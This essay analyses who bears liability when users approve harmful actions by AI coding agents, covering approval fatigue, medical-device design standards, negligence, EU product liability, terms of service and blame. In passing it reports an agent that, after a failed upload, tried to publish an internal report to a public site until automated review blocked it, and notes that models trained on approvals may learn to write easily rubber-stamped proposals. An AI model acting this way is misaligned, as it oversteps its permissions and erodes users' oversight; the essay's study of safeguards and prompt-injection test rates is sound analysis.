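These rules protect people from decisions that organizations make about them. A developer who approves `setup.sh` isn't the subject of any decision, so Article 22 doesn't protect them if the script deletes their files. The AI Act's high-risk categories don't cover an ordinary coding agent either. Neither law generally applies to someone using an agent for purely personal purposes.

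The rules do apply when an agent's user makes decisions about others at work. Suppose a recruiter's agent reads 200 applications, proposes 150 rejections and asks for approval to send each email. If the recruiter clicks "Allow" 150 times in ten minutes, each applicant gets four seconds. The employer would struggle to persuade a court like Amsterdam's that a human had made those decisions, even though its log would show a human approval for each one. If a standing rule let the agent send the emails without asking, there would be no human review.

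The test is still a useful way to judge a click that concerns the user's own affairs, even though no law requires it there. The developer facing the fifty-first prompt has complete authority and may well be competent to judge a script. But the prompt doesn't show what the script does, and the developer has stopped considering each request. In a dispute about a decision covered by Article 22, a review like this would probably count as token.

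Courts would have to adapt the test to apply it to disputes between users and makers of agents. Uber chose its reviewers in Kraków, so a judge could reasonably expect it to prove that they were qualified. The maker of an agent sells to almost anyone and can't vouch for its users' skills. But it could use its logs to show what each prompt disclosed and how long the prompt stayed open before the click. To prove that a user's review was real, the maker would need evidence of that kind, just as Uber needed more than the agreement of two employees.

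## Design standards and when a prompt itself is negligent

Engineers who design medical devices have dealt with inattentive users for decades, and they think the maker should try to prevent most of the resulting mistakes through design.

### Use error and abnormal use

The international standard IEC 62366-1 covers how makers of medical devices should design and test the parts that people operate. Its central term, use error, means a user's act or omission that leads to a result the maker didn't intend or the user didn't expect, whether or not the user was careless. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Human Factors* page lists the standard among those the agency recognizes.

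The FDA's own definition of use error is a little narrower. *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) defines it as an act or omission that differs from what the maker expected, has a result the user didn't expect, could cause harm, and isn't due solely to a device failure. Abnormal use is an intentional act or omission, such as sabotage or reckless use, that no reasonable interface design could have dealt with.

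A developer who approves `setup.sh` out of habit and loses a folder has made a use error. Writing a program to press "Allow" on every prompt, on a laptop full of clients' medical records, would be closer to abnormal use. Bypass mode is harder to classify. Using it on such a laptop is reckless, and Anthropic warns against it, but the company built the mode and could restrict where it runs.

The FDA's list of hazards includes inappropriate uses, such as bad habits, that the maker anticipated and could have made safer but didn't. That is a fairly direct answer to any maker who argues that reflexive approval can't be a use error because every maker now expects it.

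None of this binds companies that make coding agents, and the guidance doesn't strictly bind device makers either. But a court deciding what careful design looks like could reasonably consult it.

### The order of safeguards

ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, ranks safeguards by effectiveness. A manufacturer should first make the design safe, then add protective measures, and only then rely on information such as manuals and training.

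The FDA's example of safe design is a connector that won't fit the wrong part. For an agent, safe design could mean no access to the live database, or a delete command that only moves files to a recoverable folder. Information comes last because users have to remember it, may not have the manual with them, and gradually forget their training.

An approval prompt is hard to place in this order. The FDA puts warning screens in the second group, with guards and interlocks. A prompt does act as an interlock, since the software holds the command until someone clicks. But the click protects nobody unless the person has read and understood the text, and manuals rank last because they have the same weakness.

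The guidance also partly supports makers who want fewer prompts. Its examples of safe design include removing an interaction that could lead to a use error and automating tasks that people do badly. A maker could cite both in favor of automated review, but the FDA also expects makers to test that a safeguard works and creates no new hazard.

The FDA recommends that makers run a realistic test before sale, with at least 15 people from each group of users, such as professionals and the general public. They should perform every task in which a mistake could cause serious harm. The test should reveal no serious errors that a better design could remove or reduce. If 15 people did as badly as Anthropic's testers, about 13 of them would approve the dangerous command. The FDA wants data showing that a change works, so the maker couldn't then just promise clearer instructions or more training.

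Testing 15 people is enough to expose a failure that common, but it could miss a rarer one. If one user in ten makes a mistake, there is about a 21% chance that nobody in a group of 15 will make it.

### Pressing "P" to proceed

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries.

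*The Operator Interface*, a companion text to the investigation, describes what operators saw when the machine detected an error. Some errors required a complete reset. After others, the operator could press "P" to proceed, up to five times before the machine required a reset. Some messages consisted only of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64. The operator's manual didn't explain the numbers, and nothing in the materials suggested that these malfunctions could endanger a patient.

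Most of the messages had nothing to do with patient safety. A therapist at one clinic reported about 40 malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in an overdose testified that she had become insensitive to them. Her instructors had described so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, quickly corrected a typing mistake and started a radiation treatment. The machine gave the patient a massive overdose, then stopped with "Malfunction 54" and a display suggesting that he had received too little radiation. The operator pressed "P", which gave the patient another overdose, and he died five months later.

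A software fault caused the overdose, but a simpler safeguard could have prevented it. Create Digital describes a hardware interlock, missing from the Therac-25, with a fuse that blew when the error occurred. It also quotes Leveson's objection to making operators responsible for checking a machine without giving them a way to detect errors. Operators had to decide whether to press the "P" key with almost no information, much like users facing the prompt for `setup.sh`.

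Operators had also complained that entering a treatment took too long, so the manufacturer let them copy the values by pressing Return repeatedly. That change played a part in several of the accidents. So a maker shouldn't remove a check just because users find it annoying.

It also can't assume that users will notice the harm and report it. In December 1985, a woman in Yakima, Washington, developed red stripes on her hip after a treatment. The clinic kept treating her, and Leveson and Turner report that no one acknowledged the malfunction until people understood the later accidents.

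### Negligence and the Hand formula

To win a negligence claim in the United States, a user would have to show that the maker owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care. The failure must also have caused a loss that the law compensates. Judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was away. If B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the loss it would prevent, and L the size of that loss, the precaution is owed when

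B < P × L.

When several precautions are possible, the useful comparison is between what each one adds in cost and what it adds in protection.

Suppose an agent's users face a million requests a year, of which 100 are dangerous, and each dangerous action that runs costs $20,000. Each prompt takes five seconds, so prompting for every request uses about $83,000 of users' time at $60 an hour. Automated review costs $120,000, including the cost of blocking harmless actions. An undo step, which saves a copy before each change, costs $200,000 and recovers 70% of the losses. These numbers are invented, but the catch rates come from Anthropic's tester study, in which people caught 13.6% of dangerous actions, automated review caught 89%, and both together caught 89.6%.

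| Safeguards | Yearly loss | Yearly cost of safeguards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,000,000 | $0 | $2,000,000 |
| Prompt | $1,728,000 | $83,000 | $1,811,000 |
| Prompt and undo | $518,000 | $283,000 | $801,000 |
| Prompt and automated review | $208,000 | $203,000 | $411,000 |
| Automated review | $220,000 | $120,000 | $340,000 |
| Automated review and undo | $66,000 | $320,000 | $386,000 |

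Adding automated review to the prompt costs $120,000 and prevents $1.52 million in losses, so on these numbers a maker that relied on the prompt alone was negligent. Adding the undo step instead would also have been worthwhile, since it costs $200,000 and prevents $1.21 million in losses. But once automated review is in place, the undo step prevents only $154,000 in further losses, which is less than it costs. Keeping the prompt on top of automated review costs $83,000 and prevents $12,000 in losses, so the maker has no duty to prompt for every action.

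The result about keeping the prompt is fragile because it depends on the six testers who refused a command that automated review allowed, and on the rate of dangerous requests, which nobody has measured. If more than about one request in 1,400 were dangerous, the prompt would be worth keeping. The FDA considers the probability of a use error so hard to determine that it tells device makers to look mainly at how severe the harm could be.

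The averages also hide differences between kinds of loss. Anthropic describes an agent inside the company that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but automated review blocked the attempt. An undo step can restore a deleted folder but can't retrieve a report that strangers have copied, so a court could expect different safeguards for deletions and leaks.

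The user must also prove that the missing safeguard would have prevented their own loss. For a plainly dangerous command, an 89% catch rate makes that more likely than not. Proving it would be much harder for an ambiguous command, since automated review missed 81% of the unauthorized actions in the test by Ji and colleagues.

### Good warnings on bad products

The user can also sue under product liability law. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, published in 1998, is an influential summary of US law on the subject. It treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting that alternative made the product not reasonably safe. The test for failure to warn is similar, with reasonable warnings in place of the alternative design.

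The prompt for `setup.sh` could fail both tests. It doesn't warn the user that nobody has checked the script. But makers generally don't have to warn about obvious dangers, and an experienced developer knows that unread scripts are dangerous. The design claim looks stronger, because an obvious danger doesn't automatically defeat it.

Under comment l of the Restatement, even a much better prompt wouldn't be enough if the maker could reasonably have designed the danger out, because a warning is no substitute for a reasonably safe design. According to the comment, users may be inattentive or lack the motivation to follow a warning. The previous Restatement, from 1965, allowed sellers to assume that people would read and obey warnings.

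The Texas Supreme Court applied the newer approach in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez* (1998). A mechanic had put a 16-inch tire on a 16.5-inch rim despite a prominent warning on the tire, which exploded. The court upheld a finding that the tire was defective because a safer design was available.

In *"Good" Warnings, Bad Products, and Cognitive Limitations* (1994), the legal scholar Howard Latin argued that a good warning shouldn't excuse a product's maker who could foresee users' mistakes and reduce them with a better design. Courts often treated a clear warning as the end of the maker's responsibility. Latin objected that this assumed people read, understand and remember every warning, when they are actually distracted, overconfident and surrounded by more warnings than they can follow.

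The main objection is that protecting careless customers raises prices or removes features for careful ones. That worry is fair when carelessness is unusual, but it is less persuasive for approval prompts, because most of Anthropic's testers made the mistake.

The user still needs evidence that the alternative works. Anthropic commissioned prompt-injection tests from Trajectory Labs. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attacks succeeded when Codex had full access and 5.83% when it used automated review. Against recent Claude models, automated review reduced the rate from 0.09% to zero. This kind of safeguard can therefore protect one agent substantially but add little to another whose model already resists these attacks well.

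US law has further obstacles. Product liability covers injuries and damage to property other than the product itself, but usually not purely financial losses. Courts have not settled whether deleted data counts as property or when software counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product-defect claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies proceed, but only where they concerned the app's design. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether an agent's approval prompt was defective or negligent.

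### The EU's new liability rules

European law is clearer about software. The revised Product Liability Directive, the European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024), treats software as a product whether it runs on the user's machine or in the cloud. Makers are liable for harm from a defective product even if they took reasonable care. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected from 9 December.

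Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product, which under the directive's introductory text includes some misuse, such as operating machinery without concentrating. Approval fatigue fits that description well. Under the same text, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

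If a product exists only to prevent damage, like a smoke alarm, its failure to do so also counts against it. That would clearly apply to a separate program sold to check an agent's commands, but less clearly to a prompt inside a coding agent, whose main purpose is to write software. The maker could also point out that selling a better safeguard doesn't by itself make an earlier product defective.

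The directive covers only some kinds of loss:

| What the agent does | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Deletes a user's only copy of family photos | Yes |
| Deletes photos that the user can restore from a free backup | Probably not, because there is no financial loss |
| Deletes a developer's work database | No |
| Pays a false invoice | No |
| Leaks a password | No, although data-protection law may apply |

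The exclusions cover most of the harm that coding agents do at work. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) similarly argues that businesses selling agents under their own brand would be liable for harm to people but not for lost money. It contrasts this with JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear losses from an AI agent.

Free open-source software supplied outside a business is also excluded, which may leave someone like Summer Yue without a claim over OpenClaw. But a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for its defects.

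For covered losses, a user with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, which could include its prompt logs and catch rates. If the maker refuses, the court presumes the product was defective, though the maker may try to rebut this. The maker can't contract out of liability, so Claude Code's bypass-mode warning couldn't exclude it. The user's own fault can still reduce the compensation.

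A maker would be taking a risk if it chose not to measure approval fatigue, though these disclosure rules might tempt it to do so. It can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect, but the test is the most advanced knowledge available, regardless of what the maker knew. Now that Anthropic's 13.6% figure is public, a maker would struggle to argue that the problem was undiscoverable.

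Each member state has to put the directive into its own law by 9 December, and some will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* reports that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by July 2026, while twelve other states had drafts. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), but as of 4 December Austria's parliament still had no government bill. An individual generally can't enforce a directive directly against a company, so users in late countries may have to rely on the old rules. National courts should interpret those rules in line with the directive as far as possible.

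Some EU lawmakers want to go further, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported in October that lawmakers were split over bringing back separate liability rules for AI.

### What a careful designer would measure

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, proposes a way for banks to show that human approval of an agent's actions is real. Hsu is a former head of the agency that supervises US national banks. Under the draft, a bank can't claim that people approve every material action just because the software is set to require it. Its logs must show that reviewers take time and sometimes edit or reject proposals. If the logs show reflexive approval, the bank must classify the agent as one that works alone and asks for help only when it needs it.

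The suggested indicators include how long people take to approve, how often they edit or refuse, and whether the prompt names the specific thing the action will affect. Approval time is useful mainly when it is very short. Someone who approves a 200-word script in half a second hasn't read it, but someone who takes a minute may have been doing something else. A refusal rate alone can't separate careful reviewers from careless ones.

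Hsu and colleagues also suggest planting test requests. The bank would occasionally propose a wrong but harmless action, see whether the reviewer refuses it, and intercept it before it runs. This measures the catch rate directly, though the bank should also count refusals of ordinary requests.

One person won't see enough planted requests to measure their catch rate precisely. Someone who catches 10 of 20 could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%. If one prompt in 100 were planted, a team of 50 people who each answer 100 prompts a day would produce 1,000 results in 20 working days, enough to estimate the team's catch rate to within about three percentage points.

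Planted tests make wrong actions more frequent, which would probably make reviewers more careful, so the results would overstate how well they'd do without the tests. That is fine if the tests are permanent, but misleading if the bank runs them for a month and then stops. The bank should also tell reviewers in advance that some requests will be tests, without saying which, because they may otherwise conclude that the agent is broken.

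It is uncertain whether a maker has a legal duty to run such tests. The case for a duty is strongest when a company relies on human approval as its main safeguard, has the logs, and could easily plant tests.

*FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the FDA may let makers skip a new user test when they modify a device, if they have objective evidence that the existing safeguards still work. An agent's maker could follow the same rule whenever it changes the wording of its prompts or the model behind them, testing again with users unless it has such evidence.

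### What makers can say in reply

Makers can fairly object that nobody has settled how a prompt should work. Hsu and colleagues say that no published standard specifies how to state, in testable form, what a deployed agent may do and how autonomously. It would be unfair to blame a company for missing a standard that didn't exist, but following common practice isn't a complete defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held the owner of two tugs responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most other tugs lacked them too, but radios were cheap and available.

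Removing prompts can also cause harm. Automated review misses some dangerous commands, and a user who would have caught one of them might sue over the missing prompt. Anthropic has tried to reduce such misses in Claude Code by giving the automated reviewer more information, such as whether there are unsaved code changes that a command could discard. A prompt could show users the same information, so designers can provide it whether a person or an automated system reviews the command.

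Some expert users want to approve each action themselves, and a maker can offer this without making it the default. The FDA's rule about testing professionals separately would help here, because experts might review commands well in a mode where most other users would not.

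## Who is blamed when an approved action does harm

Makers of the main agent products state in their terms and help pages that the user is responsible for what the agent does, whether or not the user clicked "Allow".

### What makers put in their terms

Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), users are responsible for "all Actions", meaning anything Claude does on their behalf. The terms also tell users that they use the service "solely at your own risk" and shouldn't rely on an action they haven't independently checked. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users of dots responsible for "actions they take" and for "oversight appropriate to the task", which includes setting limits and reviewing actions. Users must also watch their accounts and promptly report payment errors to the bank or payment provider. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*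 tells users they are responsible for Gemini's actions, "including mistakes and unexpected results like purchases".

None of this depends on the user clicking to approve an action. In August 2026, Anthropic told Claude Code users in its documentation that they were "responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety" before approving them. By late November, it was describing auto mode as a model that reviews actions "instead of you", though it still advised users to review commands before approving them. But the clause on "all Actions" makes no exception for actions that only the software reviewed.

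Makers sometimes tell users to review actions but also give them a way to skip the review. In *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*, Google tells users to review each task before confirming it, then mentions a "Confirm all" button. Makers also know about approval fatigue. Anthropic wrote in *Beyond permission prompts* that constantly clicking "approve" can lead to it.

The terms also limit what the company will pay if it is at fault, but the limit depends on where the user lives.

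| Product and user | Most the company agrees to pay |
|---|---|
| Claude, general consumer terms | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| Claude, UK consumers | Six months' fees or £100, whichever is greater, with exceptions |
| ChatGPT, outside Europe | Twelve months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| ChatGPT, European consumers | No fixed limit |

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply outside Europe, also send most disputes to individual arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* instead promise "reasonable skill and care", accept responsibility for reasonably foreseeable losses, and apply the $100 limit only to business use. The UK version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) also accepts responsibility for foreseeable losses but caps most of them. The cap does not apply to death or injury caused by negligence,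 or to a paying subscriber's right to a service of satisfactory quality. The UK version also forbids business use, so a freelance developer who relied on it would start with a weak claim.

### Clauses that may not hold up

These differences partly reflect consumer law. Under an EU directive, a standard term doesn't bind consumers if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to their detriment. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the terms of six AI services, including Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, as they stood in November 2025. All six made users liable for both what they typed and what the service produced. None accepted liability for either or explained how users could meet their responsibilities.

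Pandit and colleagues argue that this imbalance is potentially unfair, because the provider controls the model and the user can only change the input. They say the same of blanket disclaimers of quality and of clauses that let the company change the service without notice. Their study reports no court endorsing this argument, and it looked at outputs rather than agents' actions. A maker could reply that an approval prompt gives the user control. That reply is weaker if few users read the prompts, and it doesn't apply to actions that ran without one.

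European courts may refuse to enforce a clause that makes users responsible for every mistake, or a £100 cap on the company's liability for its own negligence. US courts are generally more willing to enforce caps, although many won't let a company limit its liability for gross negligence. Consumer law usually doesn't protect someone using an agent for work.

### A job that users are badly placed to do

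Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the work of oversight now falls "almost entirely on users", while the products undermine users' ability to do it. Users have to pursue their own goals while checking the agent's plans, commands and explanations, which arrive faster than anyone can read them.

They also think the problem gets worse with use. People who delegate a task get less practice at it, so they become less able to judge whether the agent has done it properly. If a company trains its models on users' approvals, it may reward proposals that are easy to approve without checking. For example, if tired users accept confident summaries, the model would learn to write more of them.

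Their proposals would give makers and employers more of the work. Software could ask users to record their own view before showing the agent's recommendation, or group related changes for a single review. Employers could schedule breaks, plant known errors, and bar anyone who benefits from an action from approving it. That last measure can't work for someone using an agent alone, because the same person approves the action and wants the task finished.

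Experiments on prompts give good support to the argument about attention. The argument about lost skills is less secure, because much of the evidence comes from other kinds of automation, essay writing, or self-reports. Mitchell and colleagues also say that the tools users need are virtually absent, which seems too strong for products that offer sandboxes and deny rules. Still, a contract that treats the user as the main safeguard is hard to defend if the maker's design wears down the user's attention.

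### The moral crumple zone

The public may blame the user even where the contract doesn't hold up. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) draws a comparison with the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, a person who had little control over it can absorb the blame in a similar way, except that the person is now protecting the technology's reputation.

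One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, because they thought it had too much water. Early headlines blamed human error, even though the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, the reading operators relied on was misleading, and managers had put up with a recurring blockage for weeks.

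Tesla's 2015 proposal for automated lane changes is a closer match to an approval prompt. Drivers would "sign off" on each lane change by using the turn signal, and they would remain responsible for a maneuver the car had chosen.

Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software had misclassified the pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the automatic braking that came with the car. Uber had also given one person the job of watching a car that rarely needed help, and that safety driver had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. US crash investigators named the driver's distraction as the immediate cause, but also criticized Uber for doing too little about the complacency that automation produces.

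RaDonda Vaught's serious mistakes didn't excuse the hospital's either. Someone who did something wrong can still be a crumple zone if they get far more than their share of the blame.

Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, an agent's user can stop a harmful action just by refusing it. The idea therefore fits a prompt that hid everything important, like the one for `setup.sh`, better than a prompt that plainly names a valuable folder. But the log makes the user easy to blame in both cases. By the time the public heard about the Therac-25 accidents, months of investigation had pointed to the machine, whereas after an agent deletes something, the user's approval may be the first fact anyone finds.

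Elish writes about perceptions of blame, not legal liability. She chose cases that illustrate the idea, so they can't show how common it is. Perceptions can still affect legal claims, because people who think they were at fault may never make one. Summer Yue, for example, publicly took the blame for the deleted inbox.

### How people divide the blame in experiments

Edmond Awad and colleagues tested how people divide blame in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). Participants read about fatal crashes in cars with two drivers, one in charge and one able to override. Either driver could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants put less of the blame on the machine.

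When an agent proposes a harmful deletion and the user approves it, both have made a mistake. If the result carries over to agents, people will tend to blame the agent too little. Awad and colleagues similarly warned that juries might do too little to make car manufacturers fix their software.

In a 2023 study by Louis Longin, Bahador Bahrami and Ophelia Deroy, people assigned some responsibility to a car's warning system if it used AI, but not if it was purely mechanical, even though they regarded both as tools. They gave the AI more credit when the driver avoided an accident than blame when the driver didn't. Kevin Tobia and colleagues (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. Participants judged doctors who accepted an AI's advice to give standard care less liable than those who rejected it. So accepting a machine's advice can protect a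 person when the advice is normal practice.

All three studies used imagined cases, and none involved a long run of approval prompts. Researchers could test whether people treat approval fatigue as an excuse by describing the same deletion to every participant and varying how many harmless requests the user had already approved.

### Whether inattention deserves blame

Suppose someone asks an agent to free up space on a laptop and approves 49 deletions of temporary files. The fiftieth prompt is for deleting a folder called `family-scans`, which holds the only digital copies of several thousand old photographs. The user clicks "Allow" without taking in the name.

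Some philosophers would look for an earlier choice to blame, an approach known as tracing. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but they chose to drink before driving. Tracing works for a user who noticed around the twentieth prompt that they had stopped reading and kept approving anyway. It works less well for a user who never noticed, because each early click was reasonable and habituation needs no decision. Manuel Vargas has objected to tracing because people often couldn't have foreseen where an earlier choice or habit would lead. It may be better to trace the loss to the decision to let an agent delete files without making a backup.

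George Sher argues that people can be responsible for a lapse even if no earlier choice of theirs led to it. In *Who Knew?* (2009), he describes a woman who leaves her dog in a hot car, is distracted by a problem at her children's school, and forgets the dog. She never chose to forget, but most people would still hold her responsible. Sher thinks people can be responsible for missing something they should have realized from the evidence they had, if the lapse comes from their own attitudes and traits. The photographs case seems to meet the first condition, because the name was on the screen and the user knew what it meant.

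The second condition is harder to meet. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command, so a lapse like this is weak evidence about the particular user. Sher could answer that a common failing is still the person's own. But although most people can read any one prompt, they may not be able to stay alert through fifty.

Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman argue that people are blameworthy for a wrong they didn't know they were committing only if their ignorance came from an earlier wrong they did knowingly. They would excuse the user who never registered the name, but not one who thought "I really should check this" and clicked anyway. The obvious objection is that this excuses people who fail to notice a danger because they don't care enough to look. The view also makes blame depend on a thought that no log records, and Rosen accepts that we can therefore rarely be confident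 that anyone is blameworthy.

Sher's approach seems the most plausible for the photographs, but it supports only mild blame, because the maker's design helped cause the lapse. Negligence law is also closest to Sher's approach. Its standard is what a reasonable person would have noticed, so a user can be legally at fault without having been aware of any danger.

### Why users should carry some of it

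Users do make real decisions. As OpenAI points out in its terms, they decide what access, authority and instructions to give a dot. Someone who connects an agent to their only copy of a folder has taken a risk they could easily have avoided.

The user clearing the laptop also gained from delegating, by saving an afternoon. It would be odd for them to keep that whole benefit while the maker paid for every loss. But the maker gains too, from the subscription, which supports sharing the loss rather than leaving it all with the user.

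The best reason to hold users partly responsible is probably that they know things the maker doesn't. Only the user can say whether the photographs in a folder exist anywhere else, or whether a file that looks like rubbish is evidence in a lawsuit. The maker knows how often people approve dangerous commands and which designs reduce the number. It would make sense to hold each side responsible mainly for the facts that only it had. The user would then bear little responsibility for approving an obscure script, and more for approving the deletion of a folder they named themselves.

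### What a court could do with the click

Comparative fault lets a court divide the loss between the user and the maker. Once the user has established a claim against the maker, the maker can argue that the user was careless too. The court then reduces the user's compensation by their share of the fault, weighing the click as evidence rather than treating it as an automatic defense. To set the shares, US courts commonly consider how aware each side was of the risk and how closely its conduct was connected to the harm.

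The prompt's wording would therefore matter, as would the number of prompts that came before it, how long it stayed open, and what the maker knew about approval fatigue. Under US product law, buyers also generally don't have to search a new product for hidden defects, which helps a user who trusted the agent's description of a command.

In this example, scanning the photographs again costs $10,000, and the shares of fault below are invented to show how the same click could lead to different results. US states follow three main rules. Some reduce the compensation by the user's share of the fault, however large. Most also refuse any compensation once that share passes a threshold, usually around half. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia still generally refuse it in negligence cases if the injured person was at fault at all.

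| What the user did | User's share | Reduction only | Reduction with a threshold | Any fault bars the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved an obscure script that deleted the folder | 10% | $9,000 | $9,000 | $0 |
| Approved a prompt that named the folder | 30% | $7,000 | $7,000 | $0 |
| Knew they had stopped reading, had no backup, and carried on | 60% | $4,000 | $0 | $0 |

If the court found that the user wasn't careless in approving the script, the user would get the full $10,000 under every rule. The UK's scam-refund scheme is more generous to careless customers, who lose their refund only if they were grossly negligent.

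The contract could still take away most of an award. For someone who has paid $20 a month for at least a year, the general limits on liability are $120 for Claude and $240 for ChatGPT. To collect most of the money, a user who proved a $7,000 claim would have to persuade the court or arbitrator not to enforce the limit.

If the photographs belonged to someone else, the user's approval normally wouldn't reduce the owner's compensation, because the owner didn't approve anything. The owner could claim against the user, the maker or both. But Anthropic's general terms require users to cover the company's losses from claims arising from their use of Claude's actions. If that clause is enforceable, Anthropic could pay the owner and then recover the money from the user.
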